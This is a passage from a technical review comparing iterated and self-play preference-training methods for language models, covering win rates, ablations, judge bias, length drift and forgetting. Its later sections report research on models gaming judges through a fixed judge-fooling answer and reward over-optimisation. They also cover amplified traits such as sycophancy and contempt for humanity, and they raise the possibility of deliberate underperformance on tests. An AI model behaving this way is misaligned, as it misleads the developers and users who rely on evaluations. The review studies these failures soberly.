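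Both models also wrote much longer answers. The grading instructions reward concise answers, but nothing else in the procedure controls length. About 5% of the final Llama model's answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, so some broke off early. Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. In the third round they grew by another 40%, while Mistral's win rate against a second opponent, the older GPT-4-0613, fell from 38.7% to 38.2%.

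Llama's 8-billion-parameter model finished above the 70-billion-parameter one, but this is weaker evidence for DNO than it seems. Tsai and colleagues point out that SimPO, an offline method, had already produced a similar result. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that the method took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 44.7% on the public AlpacaEval leaderboard, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 34.4%. SPPO reached 38.8% from the same 8-billion-parameter model. SimPO and SPPO used different training data, so these scores don't show that SimPO is the better algorithm, but they do show that a model can score in the forties without a game or repeated rounds.

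The offline DPO baseline reached 37.0% with Llama and 7.1% with Mistral. DNO scored 8 to 11 points higher, but that gap does not measure the value of fresh samples, because the offline runs used UltraFeedback's older answers and labels and none from GPT-4o. SPPO and online DPO both ended below the starting Llama model. The researchers draw no conclusion from this, since they tuned only the learning rate for those two methods. Their caution is sensible because the choice between two learning rates changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points across their experiments, more than most published differences between methods.

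### Cheaper judges

A three-round run took 35 to 45 hours, with four A100 GPUs for sampling and training, and needed about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o as the judge. To test whether the judge had to be proprietary, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with an open-weight model that was larger than the model being trained and from the same family.

With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the small Llama model reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% and kept 62% of its gain. With Mistral Large 2 as judge, Mistral reached 16.3% and kept 82% of its gain. Against GPT-4-0613, Llama kept only 45% of its gain, while Mistral matched the run that used GPT-4o.

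The Mistral result is less convincing when broken down by round. The win rate reached 16.4% after the first round, when answers already averaged 8,264 characters, and never went higher. The runs also do not show that DNO works without any proprietary model, because the researchers did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers. They claim only that an open-weight model can do the scoring.

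### What happens when parts of DNO are removed

Tsai and colleagues also tested versions of the method with individual parts removed or changed. They used Llama 3.1 8B and compared each version with a separate run of the full procedure. All win rates below are against GPT-4o.

| Variant | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
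| Teacher's answer always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Without the teacher's answers, the length-controlled win rate fell by 6.9 points. It was still 5.3 points above the starting model's, so GPT-4o's scores were useful even without its answers.

Leaving out pairs from earlier rounds lowered the score by 8.9 points. That variant started from a model with extra supervised fine-tuning, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a full run from the same starting point. The earlier pairs are meant to keep old faults from returning, but the researchers looked only at overall scores and did not check whether any faults came back.

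Always preferring the teacher's answer, as SPIN does with the dataset's, lowered the score by 8.7 points. In the main Llama run, this rule quickly went out of date. GPT-4o rated its own answers 4.86 out of 6 on average in the first round and the model's 3.28. The averages were practically equal in the second round, and the model's was 0.26 points higher in the third. Rosset and colleagues had found the same order in their tests, with 22.6% for the full method, 21.6% when only teacher-preferred pairs counted, and 16.2% for the SPIN rule.

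The raw win rates make these effects much less certain. They barely changed when the teacher's answers were left out, and against GPT-4-0613 they rose from 64.2% to 66.2%. Nearly all of the 6.9-point difference comes from the length adjustment, which raised the full procedure's score by 2.1 points and lowered the score of the version without the teacher's answers by 3.9. This is odd because the adjustment is meant to offset a judge's preference for longer answers, and the full procedure's answers were twice as long. Nobody has validated the adjustment for answers of more than 5,000 characters.

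Two other settings had little effect. Taking one, three, five or seven samples per prompt gave win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. Raising the required score gap from one point to five cut the number of training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. Training on just those 1,815 pairs raised the starting model's win rate by more than six points.

The run with one sample per prompt had no self-play comparisons, because every pair set the model's only answer against GPT-4o's. DNO's theory relies on comparing the model's own answers with each other, yet this run scored 44.9%, slightly above the 43.9% of the five-sample run, in which almost half of the pairs were such comparisons.

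All these results come from single runs, and supposedly similar runs differ substantially. The full procedure in the table used the standard score gap of two points and scored 43.9%, while the run with the same gap in the sweep, which had its own training scripts, scored 37.7%. That 6.2-point difference is about as large as the effect of removing the teacher's answers.

### GPT-4o as teacher, judge and opponent

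In these experiments GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, judged the benchmark and was one of the two opponents. A model could therefore gain by writing more like GPT-4o without giving better answers. GPT-4o's answer was chosen in 23% to 67% of the new pairs, depending on the model and round. That answer always came last in the list GPT-4o scored, so any bias for or against the last position would have affected it every time.

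*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which Tsai and colleagues cite, measured how much judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the result, and about 3% to 9% when the generator and judge only belonged to the same family. These figures make it likely that part of DNO's measured gains reflects a resemblance to GPT-4o, but they come from other experiments, so subtracting them from those gains would not give a corrected result.

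The runs with open-weight judges are only a partial check. Llama gained 8.4 points with scores from Llama 3.1 70B and 13.6 with scores from GPT-4o. The difference may be because GPT-4o scored the answers more accurately, or because training on its scores taught the model habits that GPT-4o later rewarded as the benchmark's judge.

SPPO provides better evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation. It used no teacher, and its training judge, PairRM, learned from human preference datasets, yet it still gained 11 to 16 points on the benchmark, which GPT-4-Turbo judged. However, judges from different developers can share biases toward certain formats or a confident tone, and length control does not correct for those.

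A high win rate alone cannot establish that a model's answers are good, because answers can win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving every prompt the same answer, which was designed to fool the judge. This result does not mean that DNO's models cheat, since DNO's training never uses the benchmark.

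### How much comes from the teacher

Learning from a stronger model's feedback can look like self-improvement. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined pipelines that first imitate one model and then learn from another's judgments. According to Tsai and colleagues' summary, much of the apparent benefit of the feedback arose because the imitated model was weaker than the one giving feedback. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked better than the full pipelines.

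The original DNO experiments included a similar check, and there imitation did not explain the gains. Rosset and colleagues fine-tuned Orca-2.5 on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, substituting GPT-4-Turbo's answer wherever another model had written the preferred one. Four epochs raised the length-controlled win rate only from 10.8% to 11.6%. Four epochs of offline DPO raised it to 19.5%, and three rounds of DNO raised it to 22.6%. Training on comparisons between good and worse answers therefore helped far more than imitating good answers, and offline DPO achieved about three quarters of DNO's gain.

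Tsai and colleagues did not run an equivalent check with GPT-4o's answers. Their supervised baseline imitated UltraFeedback's top-rated answers, many of which came from models weaker than Llama 3.1 8B, and reached 33.7% after three epochs. We can infer little from this result about how much the model could have improved just by imitating GPT-4o's answers.

### How much comes from repeated sampling

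To test whether separate rounds matter, Rosset and colleagues combined the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them, and trained the starting model on them for one epoch. The length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, four points lower than with round-by-round training and slightly lower than offline DPO's. This agrees with Tang, Guo and colleagues' finding that shuffling an online run's data makes it less useful. Training in one pass probably also meant using a single reference policy, so the order alone may not explain the four-point drop. The shuffled version scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 to 7.48.

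COMAL's experiments on Qwen2-1.5B compare methods that use the same loss. Liu and colleagues ran IPO once over all the UltraFeedback prompts, with answers from the starting model, and also ran it for many rounds with fresh answers. The best model from the repeated rounds beat the single-run model in 58.8% of comparisons. INPO beat that iterated IPO model 55.3% of the time, and COMAL beat it 55.9% of the time. On this evidence, repeating the rounds helped somewhat more than adding a fixed reference, as INPO does, or updating the reference, as COMAL does. However, the repeated runs had many more updates than the single run, and the judge used in training also graded the final comparisons.

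Fresh samples can also matter because they change the opponent. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts with MPO, in one case with three rounds of self-play and in another without self-play but with the same number of prompts. GPT-4o compared each result with the starting model:

| Training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, 1 round | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| Self-play, 2 rounds | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
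| Self-play, 3 rounds | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| No self-play, all prompts | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 questions, but the gap between 79.5% and 30.1% is too large to be sampling noise. The three-round version also got clearly better scores from a separate model that rates how unsafe an answer is. On that measure, one round of self-play on a third of the prompts did about as well as training without self-play on all of them.

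Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to it. A simpler explanation may be that the model soon beats that opponent nearly every time and has little left to learn, as in Munos and colleagues' runs against the reference policy. Either way, the result shows that a method whose reward is a win rate needs an improving opponent. A reward model scores answers without an opponent, so this test does not show that playing a game works better than maximising a reward.

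### Tests against iterated DPO

A test that isolates the effect of the equilibrium objective should give a Nash-style method and iterated DPO the same starting model, prompts, judge and number of rounds. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with SPPO, iterated DPO and iterated IPO, using PairRM as the judge on three batches of 20,000 prompts. They also tested an iterated DPO model released by the company Snorkel, which had trained it from the same starting model with the same prompts and judge.

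| Method | Length-controlled, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Raw, round 3 | Length, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Iterated DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Iterated IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Snorkel's iterated DPO | – | – | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |

SPPO scored six points higher than the researchers' iterated DPO but only two points higher than Snorkel's. The two DPO versions differed by four points, so the implementation mattered more than the choice between SPPO and the better DPO run. In raw win rate, SPPO led Snorkel's model by less than one point, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.59 and 7.58. SPPO's clearest advantages over Snorkel's model were its shorter answers and its Arena-Hard score of 23.3%, compared with 20.7%.

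Even a reliable lead for SPPO would not show that targeting the Nash equilibrium caused it. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, which could help whatever judge is used, and its step size in these runs was far from the one in the theory. Iterated IPO follows the game's exact update more closely when training is accurate, yet it performed worst.

Selecting among samples gives part of the first-round improvement without any training. When PairRM picked one of 16 answers from the original Mistral model for each prompt, the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.1% to 22.5%. After one round of training with SPPO, DPO or IPO, the model reached about 24% with a single answer per prompt. In that round, the model seems to have learned from all three losses roughly what PairRM could already select from its samples.

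MNPO's experiments compared more methods on Gemma-2-9B-it. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, judged by GPT-5-mini, rose from 50.2% to 54.4% with DPO, 55.2% with SimPO, 56.0% with SPPO, 56.1% with INPO and 57.3% with MNPO. DPO achieved about 60% of MNPO's gain. Differences of one or two points are about the size of the sampling error on 805 prompts, but MNPO's lead on Arena-Hard was larger, at 52.3% against 48.0% for INPO and 45.6% for DPO. SPPO scored 43.9% on Arena-Hard, slightly below the starting model.

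Tiapkin and colleagues' results also suggest that Nash-style methods have a modest advantage at best, since Nash Prox only narrowly beat online DPO, which beat online IPO. Online DPO's scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments show that a method can produce a large gain without treating training as a game.

### Intransitive preferences

The equilibrium objective should help most when the judge's preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues tested this directly only in their game with three answers, and their language-model experiments did not measure cycles. Tsai and colleagues say they did not test intransitive preferences.

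Preference cycles cannot explain the gains in the DNO and MNPO experiments, because the judges gave numerical scores, which cannot form cycles. PairRM, the preference model used in SPPO, can produce cycles, but SPPO does not report separate results for the prompts where it did.

Even when the judge's preferences can form cycles, the equilibrium objective probably has little effect on the overall win rate. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Xu and colleagues found cycles on at most 8.5% of AlpacaEval prompts. If Nash training raised the win rate by 20 points on those prompts and had no effect on the rest, the overall win rate would rise by at most 1.7 points. A fairer test would compare Nash-style training with iterated DPO separately on the prompts where the training judge's preferences among the model's own samples form a cycle. An advantage concentrated on those prompts would be evidence for the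 equilibrium objective, while an equal advantage on all prompts would suggest that the gain comes from the loss or the tuning.

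## What goes wrong over repeated rounds

Most of the runs behind these win rates lasted three or four rounds, and several had begun to deteriorate by then. A small bias can become large over several rounds because the model generates each batch of training data after being trained on the previous one.

### Length drift in both directions

If a judge slightly favours long answers, the best of several samples will on average be longer than the worst, and training on the pair makes the model write longer answers. The next round's samples are then longer on average, and the judge again favours the longer ones. If the chosen answers are 20% longer than the average sample in each round, and each new model matches their length, answers will be 73% longer after three rounds. In Tsai and colleagues' DNO runs, Mistral's answers grew by far more than 73%.

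Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers lengthen throughout their online and semi-online chat runs, and attribute this to their reward model's bias toward longer answers. They mention two ways to counter it, a less biased reward model and a length penalty in the loss, but used neither. They chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward, which avoids the worst results but does not stop answers from getting longer during training.

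Judges also overvalue features other than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on answers altered to show one suspect feature at a time, and the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The study looks for the source of these biases in the models' training data. Its remedy is to add pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature loses.

On mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, responses can become very short instead. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, the starting model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so the chosen solutions tended to be shorter, and a model can learn from such pairs to favor short answers. When the researchers kept the reference policy fixed and trained faster, models trained with online DPO were more likely to collapse to extremely short answers, and their reward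 on held-out problems fell. When they updated the reference along with the generator, training stayed stable and solutions gradually grew longer.

Updating the reference loosens the tie to the starting model, so it is not obvious why doing so helps. The right schedule seems to depend on the method. In Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh's GRPO runs on mathematics, resetting the reference at every update caused a collapse.

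### Samples that become alike

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. Lanchantin and colleagues averaged entropy over all the tokens their models sampled. On mathematics, average entropy fell sharply under GRPO and under both online and semi-online DPO. It did not fall in the offline run, but that run's samples all came from the frozen starting model, so this measurement could not have detected a fall. Entropy fell less in chat, perhaps because the reward model used there gives graded scores, while the checker used for mathematics only marks answers right or wrong.

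A loop is less able to learn when the model's outputs have low entropy. A model with 50% accuracy might solve every problem half the time, or it might always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. With eight samples per problem, the first model produces a usable preference pair more than 99% of the time, and the second never does.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding a reward for entropy, at several strengths, to the DPO loss, but could not find a simple way to keep entropy stable throughout training. They also tried using more of each batch by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, instead of picking one of each at random, but neither the reward nor the entropy changed much.

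A penalty for leaving the reference policy has worked better in chat. Tang and colleagues, who developed RSPO, sampled 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and measured their overlap with Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied answers. Over three rounds of SPPO, which has no such penalty, Self-BLEU rose only from 0.751 to 0.758. With a reverse KL penalty, it fell from 0.747 to 0.691, and the win rate was also higher. They suggest that reverse KL, despite its reputation for reducing variety, helps here because the reference policy can already answer well in several ways, and staying near it preserves them.

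### When chosen and rejected answers converge

Even if the model's answers remain varied in wording, they can become similar in quality. The DPO gradient shows why this might slow training. Write m for the margin, the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference policy does not change during an update, so the chain rule gives

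∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x) ]

The bracket is the difference between two directions, one that makes the chosen answer more probable and one that makes the rejected answer more probable. If the two directions are nearly identical, the bracket is close to zero, and the factor σ(−m) cannot make up for this because it is always below 1.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. They also ran self-rewarding training on Llama-3.1-8B and scored the answer pairs with GPT-4o-mini. Over the run, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold, and the two answers' representations became more similar.

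The theorem explains a weaker signal better than a collapse. The gradient vanishes only if the representations coincide, and in this run the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising, from 13.3% after the first round to 19.9% after the fourth. The argument also depends on shared parameters, because if a policy stored a separate adjustable score for every response, the bracketed term would be equally large for any two different responses, however similar their meaning.

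A small quality gap also causes a problem that the theorem does not cover. As the gap shrinks, more labels will be wrong, and the updates from different pairs will increasingly cancel out.

The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is to take the two answers from different stages of training. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
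2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-graded answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If the current model grades one of these above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place. DPO then trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the temporary model is no longer needed.

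Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With GPT-4o as judge, the best length-controlled win rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 27.9% with this method and 19.9% with self-rewarding. The corresponding rates were 34.0% and 21.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 38.7% and 35.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model hardly improved under either method.

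Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. With them but without the future model, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% after four rounds. This need not conflict with the evidence that stale samples teach a model to avoid mistakes it no longer makes, because the chosen answer is still recent. Tang, Guo and colleagues had found that pairs work best when at least one answer is close to what the model would write.

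### Small gradients and the Adam optimiser

A vanishing gradient does not necessarily stop the model from changing. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimiser that divides the recent average gradient by its typical size plus a small constant ε. For a steady gradient g, the step is roughly

learning rate · g / ( |g| + ε )

With g = 10⁻⁶, the step is 99% of the learning rate when ε = 10⁻⁸ and about 1% when ε = 10⁻⁴. A very small ε therefore lets Adam take nearly full steps even when the gradient is tiny and mostly noise.

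Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly, and found that a larger ε made this less common. They suggest the mechanism above as the reason. They used 10⁻⁴ for the mathematics runs and 10⁻⁸ with stricter gradient clipping for the chat runs. A larger ε also slows learning, which a higher learning rate or looser clipping can offset. If chosen and rejected answers do converge over repeated rounds, ε should matter more in later rounds, though the researchers did not test that.

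### Confident verdicts on equivalent answers

When two answers explain the same thing in different words, a well-calibrated preference model should give each about a 50% chance of winning. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often gives one of them a win rate far from 50%, even when a separate embedding model rates their similarity above 0.9. SPPO turns these win rates directly into targets for log-probabilities, so it trains the model strongly on differences that may be meaningless.

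S-SPPO pulls the estimated win rate ŵ towards one half according to the similarity S of the chosen and rejected answers:

ŵ_new = ½ + (1 − S) · (ŵ − ½)

If two answers have a similarity of 0.95, a win rate of 90% between them becomes 52%. With SPPO's step size η at 10, this lowers the target increase in the winner's log-probability from 4 nats to 0.2. The two win probabilities for a pair still add up to one, so the game remains constant-sum, as the theory requires. A second loss term pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two answers so that they don't merge.

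Chen and colleagues repeated SPPO's experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and PairRM. The AlpacaEval columns use a GPT-4 Turbo judge.

| Round | SPPO, length-controlled | S-SPPO, length-controlled | SPPO, Arena-Hard | S-SPPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 42.2% | 44.8% | 30.1 | 30.6 |
| 3 | 44.8% | 47.5% | 29.8 | 31.5 |

After three rounds, S-SPPO had a raw win rate of 52.2%, against 46.8% for SPPO. These figures are not comparable with the 38.8% reported in the SPPO paper, which used a different judging setup. Under that setup, S-SPPO scored 41.0%, so its lead was 2.2 points rather than 5.4.

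SPPO's score on Arena-Hard drops by only 1.2 points, though the paper describes this as a severe collapse. Adjusting the labels alone gave a length-controlled win rate of 46.2%, and separating the representations alone gave 45.2%, so both parts may contribute a little.

Two answers can have similar text even when the choice between them matters. An answer recommending 5 milligrams of a drug and one recommending 50 could have almost identical embeddings. S-SPPO would treat them as nearly tied, even though training should emphasise the difference. The method is therefore better suited to open-ended chat than to tasks where a small detail decides correctness.

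### Checking labels against an earlier model

Self-rewarding models face the same problem without a separate judge. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, look for unreliable labels by asking the previous round's model to rank the answers too. If its ranking often differs from the current model's, the pairs are probably close calls. From this they estimate a consistency rate C and train on both possible labels at once:

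C · L_DPO(label) + (1 − C) · L_DPO(reversed label)

For a given pair, this loss is lowest when σ(m) = C. At C = 0.8, training pushes the margin to 1.39 and then stops, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it indefinitely. At C = 0.5, the best margin is zero, so the pair has no effect on a model that starts the round from its reference.

CREAM ranks answers by how much training has raised their log-probability, because small models often grade badly when prompted to judge answers. The CREAM paper reports that the method improved both consistency and alignment scores. It hypothesizes that gains sometimes fade in 7-billion-parameter models because bias builds up over rounds, but the better scores with CREAM are only indirect evidence for this.

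A consistency check, like averaging repeated grades, can reduce the effect of random variation but not of an error that both models share. If both rate answers as correct because they sound confident, they will agree every time and C will be high.

### Losing other skills

Training on one kind of prompt can damage skills that the judge doesn't score. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only run made the model worse at mathematics. Their further runs with online DPO show that the order of training matters. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates judged by GPT-4o.

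| Training prompts | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |

A round of chat training after mathematics training erased the gain in mathematics and left the model well below where it started. When chat training came first, the model recovered its mathematics ability and also improved at chat. The researchers suggest that chat improved because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding questions. But the two-stage models had more training than the chat-only model, which may explain some of their higher chat scores regardless of the order.

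Mixing chat and mathematics prompts in every batch kept nearly all of the mathematics gain. This remedy covers only the skills a developer thinks to include. A model trained on chat and mathematics could still lose ability in translation or law, and neither reward would detect the loss.

### Does over-optimisation accumulate?

A model that exploits its judge in one round might exploit it more in the next, or new labels might correct the judge first. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested which happens over four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model and optimised a policy against it with PPO.

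Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. The proxy reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's, and policies could move further from the starting model before their true quality fell. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each proxy on the pairs from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest pairs. Averaging the proxies from different rounds worked less well than training on all the pairs, at least with the smallest reward models.

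The starting point of each round mattered just as much. Restarting the policy from the supervised model every time was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from its latest weights over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had new labels. Its entropy had fallen, so it probably no longer wrote enough good alternatives for the better reward model to select. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

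The policy had only 410 million parameters and most of the proxies 70 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for large models. A more basic limit is that the method depends on new gold labels. Many loops in this field keep one reward model throughout, so they lack the step that made the later rounds safer here. When Tang and colleagues extended SPPO to nine rounds with PairRM as the fixed judge, the third round produced the best model, and they attribute the later decline to over-optimisation.

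### Judges that prefer their own writing

A model that grades its own answers may also be biased toward text it wrote itself. Some of this preference may be justified, because a strong model's answer may be better. So *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) uses several outside judges to separate cases where they agree with the model's choice from cases where they prefer the other answer.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes a similar comparison for three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Two of them reason at length before answering, and both gave their own answers higher win rates than the gold judgments did. Their bias was not necessarily smaller than the ordinary chat model's, so more reasoning does not seem to remove the bias.

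In ordinary self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for its own work cannot decide which one it picks. A preference for its usual style still could, and would make answers more uniform over time. Self-preference is a more direct risk in temporal self-rewarding, where the current model compares its own answers with the initial model's. Wang and colleagues also tried an outside judge, the 13-billion-parameter AutoJ, and both forms of self-rewarding improved significantly. Temporal self-rewarding still did better, so self-preference does not explain all of its advantage.

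### Traits that persist, fade or grow

A loop could also amplify habits unrelated to quality. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and then trained a series of models on their predecessors' output. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to 12 questions per trait on a 100-point scale, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the model originally given the trait.

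With supervised fine-tuning, where each cycle restarted from the initial model, traits usually persisted or faded. When models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. Most cases of amplification in chat were fragile. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew stronger with 24 seed examples but faded with 26. Repeating the amplifying chat runs with new random seeds reproduced the effect in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same seeded model and in 1 of 170 that retrained it. Amplified models often became incoherent, and some wrote almost nothing but emojis.

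Preference training was the exception. In each DPO cycle, the previous model wrote the chosen answer, the initial model wrote the rejected one, and training continued from the previous model. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, emotional style grew reliably in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and general misalignment hardly grew. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing.

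The formula for SPIN's exact update helps to explain this. With these chosen and rejected answers, an exact DPO round would give

π_j(y|x) ∝ π_(j−1)(y|x) · ( π_(j−1)(y|x) / π_0(y|x) )^(1/β)

If the previous model has doubled the odds of a superstitious answer against an ordinary one, then at β = 0.1 the next model would multiply the original odds by 2¹¹, or about 2,000. Restarting replaces the first factor with π_0, but the odds would still rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

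Restarting therefore helps only because real rounds stop far short of the exact solution. Each of Roe and colleagues' main cycles trained on only 40 to 160 pairs and used each pair once. Continuing from the previous cycle's model accumulates the small changes made in each cycle, while restarting discards them. This fits the one restarted setting in which they saw amplification, which used a constant learning rate and much more data per cycle. A developer who trains for longer in each round may get less protection from restarting than these results suggest.

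The experiment also assumes that the newest model's answer always wins. A real judge could prefer the older answer, which could halt the drift. But some practical methods share part of this design. T-SPIN's second term always treats the current model's answer as preferred to the initial model's. Temporal self-rewarding often pairs a chosen answer from a recent model with a rejected answer from the initial model, but only when the current model grades the chosen answer higher.

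### Alignment without human labels

Wolf and colleagues' results are encouraging for loops that keep collecting reliable judgments, and Roe and colleagues' results for simple imitation. Neither covers the usual case in self-play, where a learned judge labels every pair and each round starts from the previous round's weights. Such a loop has both conditions that amplified traits under DPO, a consistent preference in one direction and weights that carry over.

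The traits most at risk of being reinforced are those a judge prefers for the wrong reasons. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate because users may consistently prefer agreement. They also worry that training that rewards caution could strengthen a model's habit of deliberately underperforming on tests. Both are plausible extrapolations, but their DPO experiments included neither trait.

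Some researchers recommend limiting how many rounds build on one another and monitoring for undesirable traits that people tend to rate highly. Restarting from the initial model removes habits that earlier rounds added, but training with the same biased judge will reintroduce its bias. Restarting also loses whatever the model gained from earlier rounds, and most of the iterated methods with high win rates instead continue from the previous model.

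A developer can replace most human labels and still have people check the judge. If people label 400 pairs of the newest model's answers each round, they would usually detect a fall in the judge's accuracy from 80% to 70%, because a drop that size is more than three times the standard error. The pairs have to be new each round because an old test set would not show the kind of decline Anthropic found in 2022, when its reward model agreed with people less often on later models' answers.
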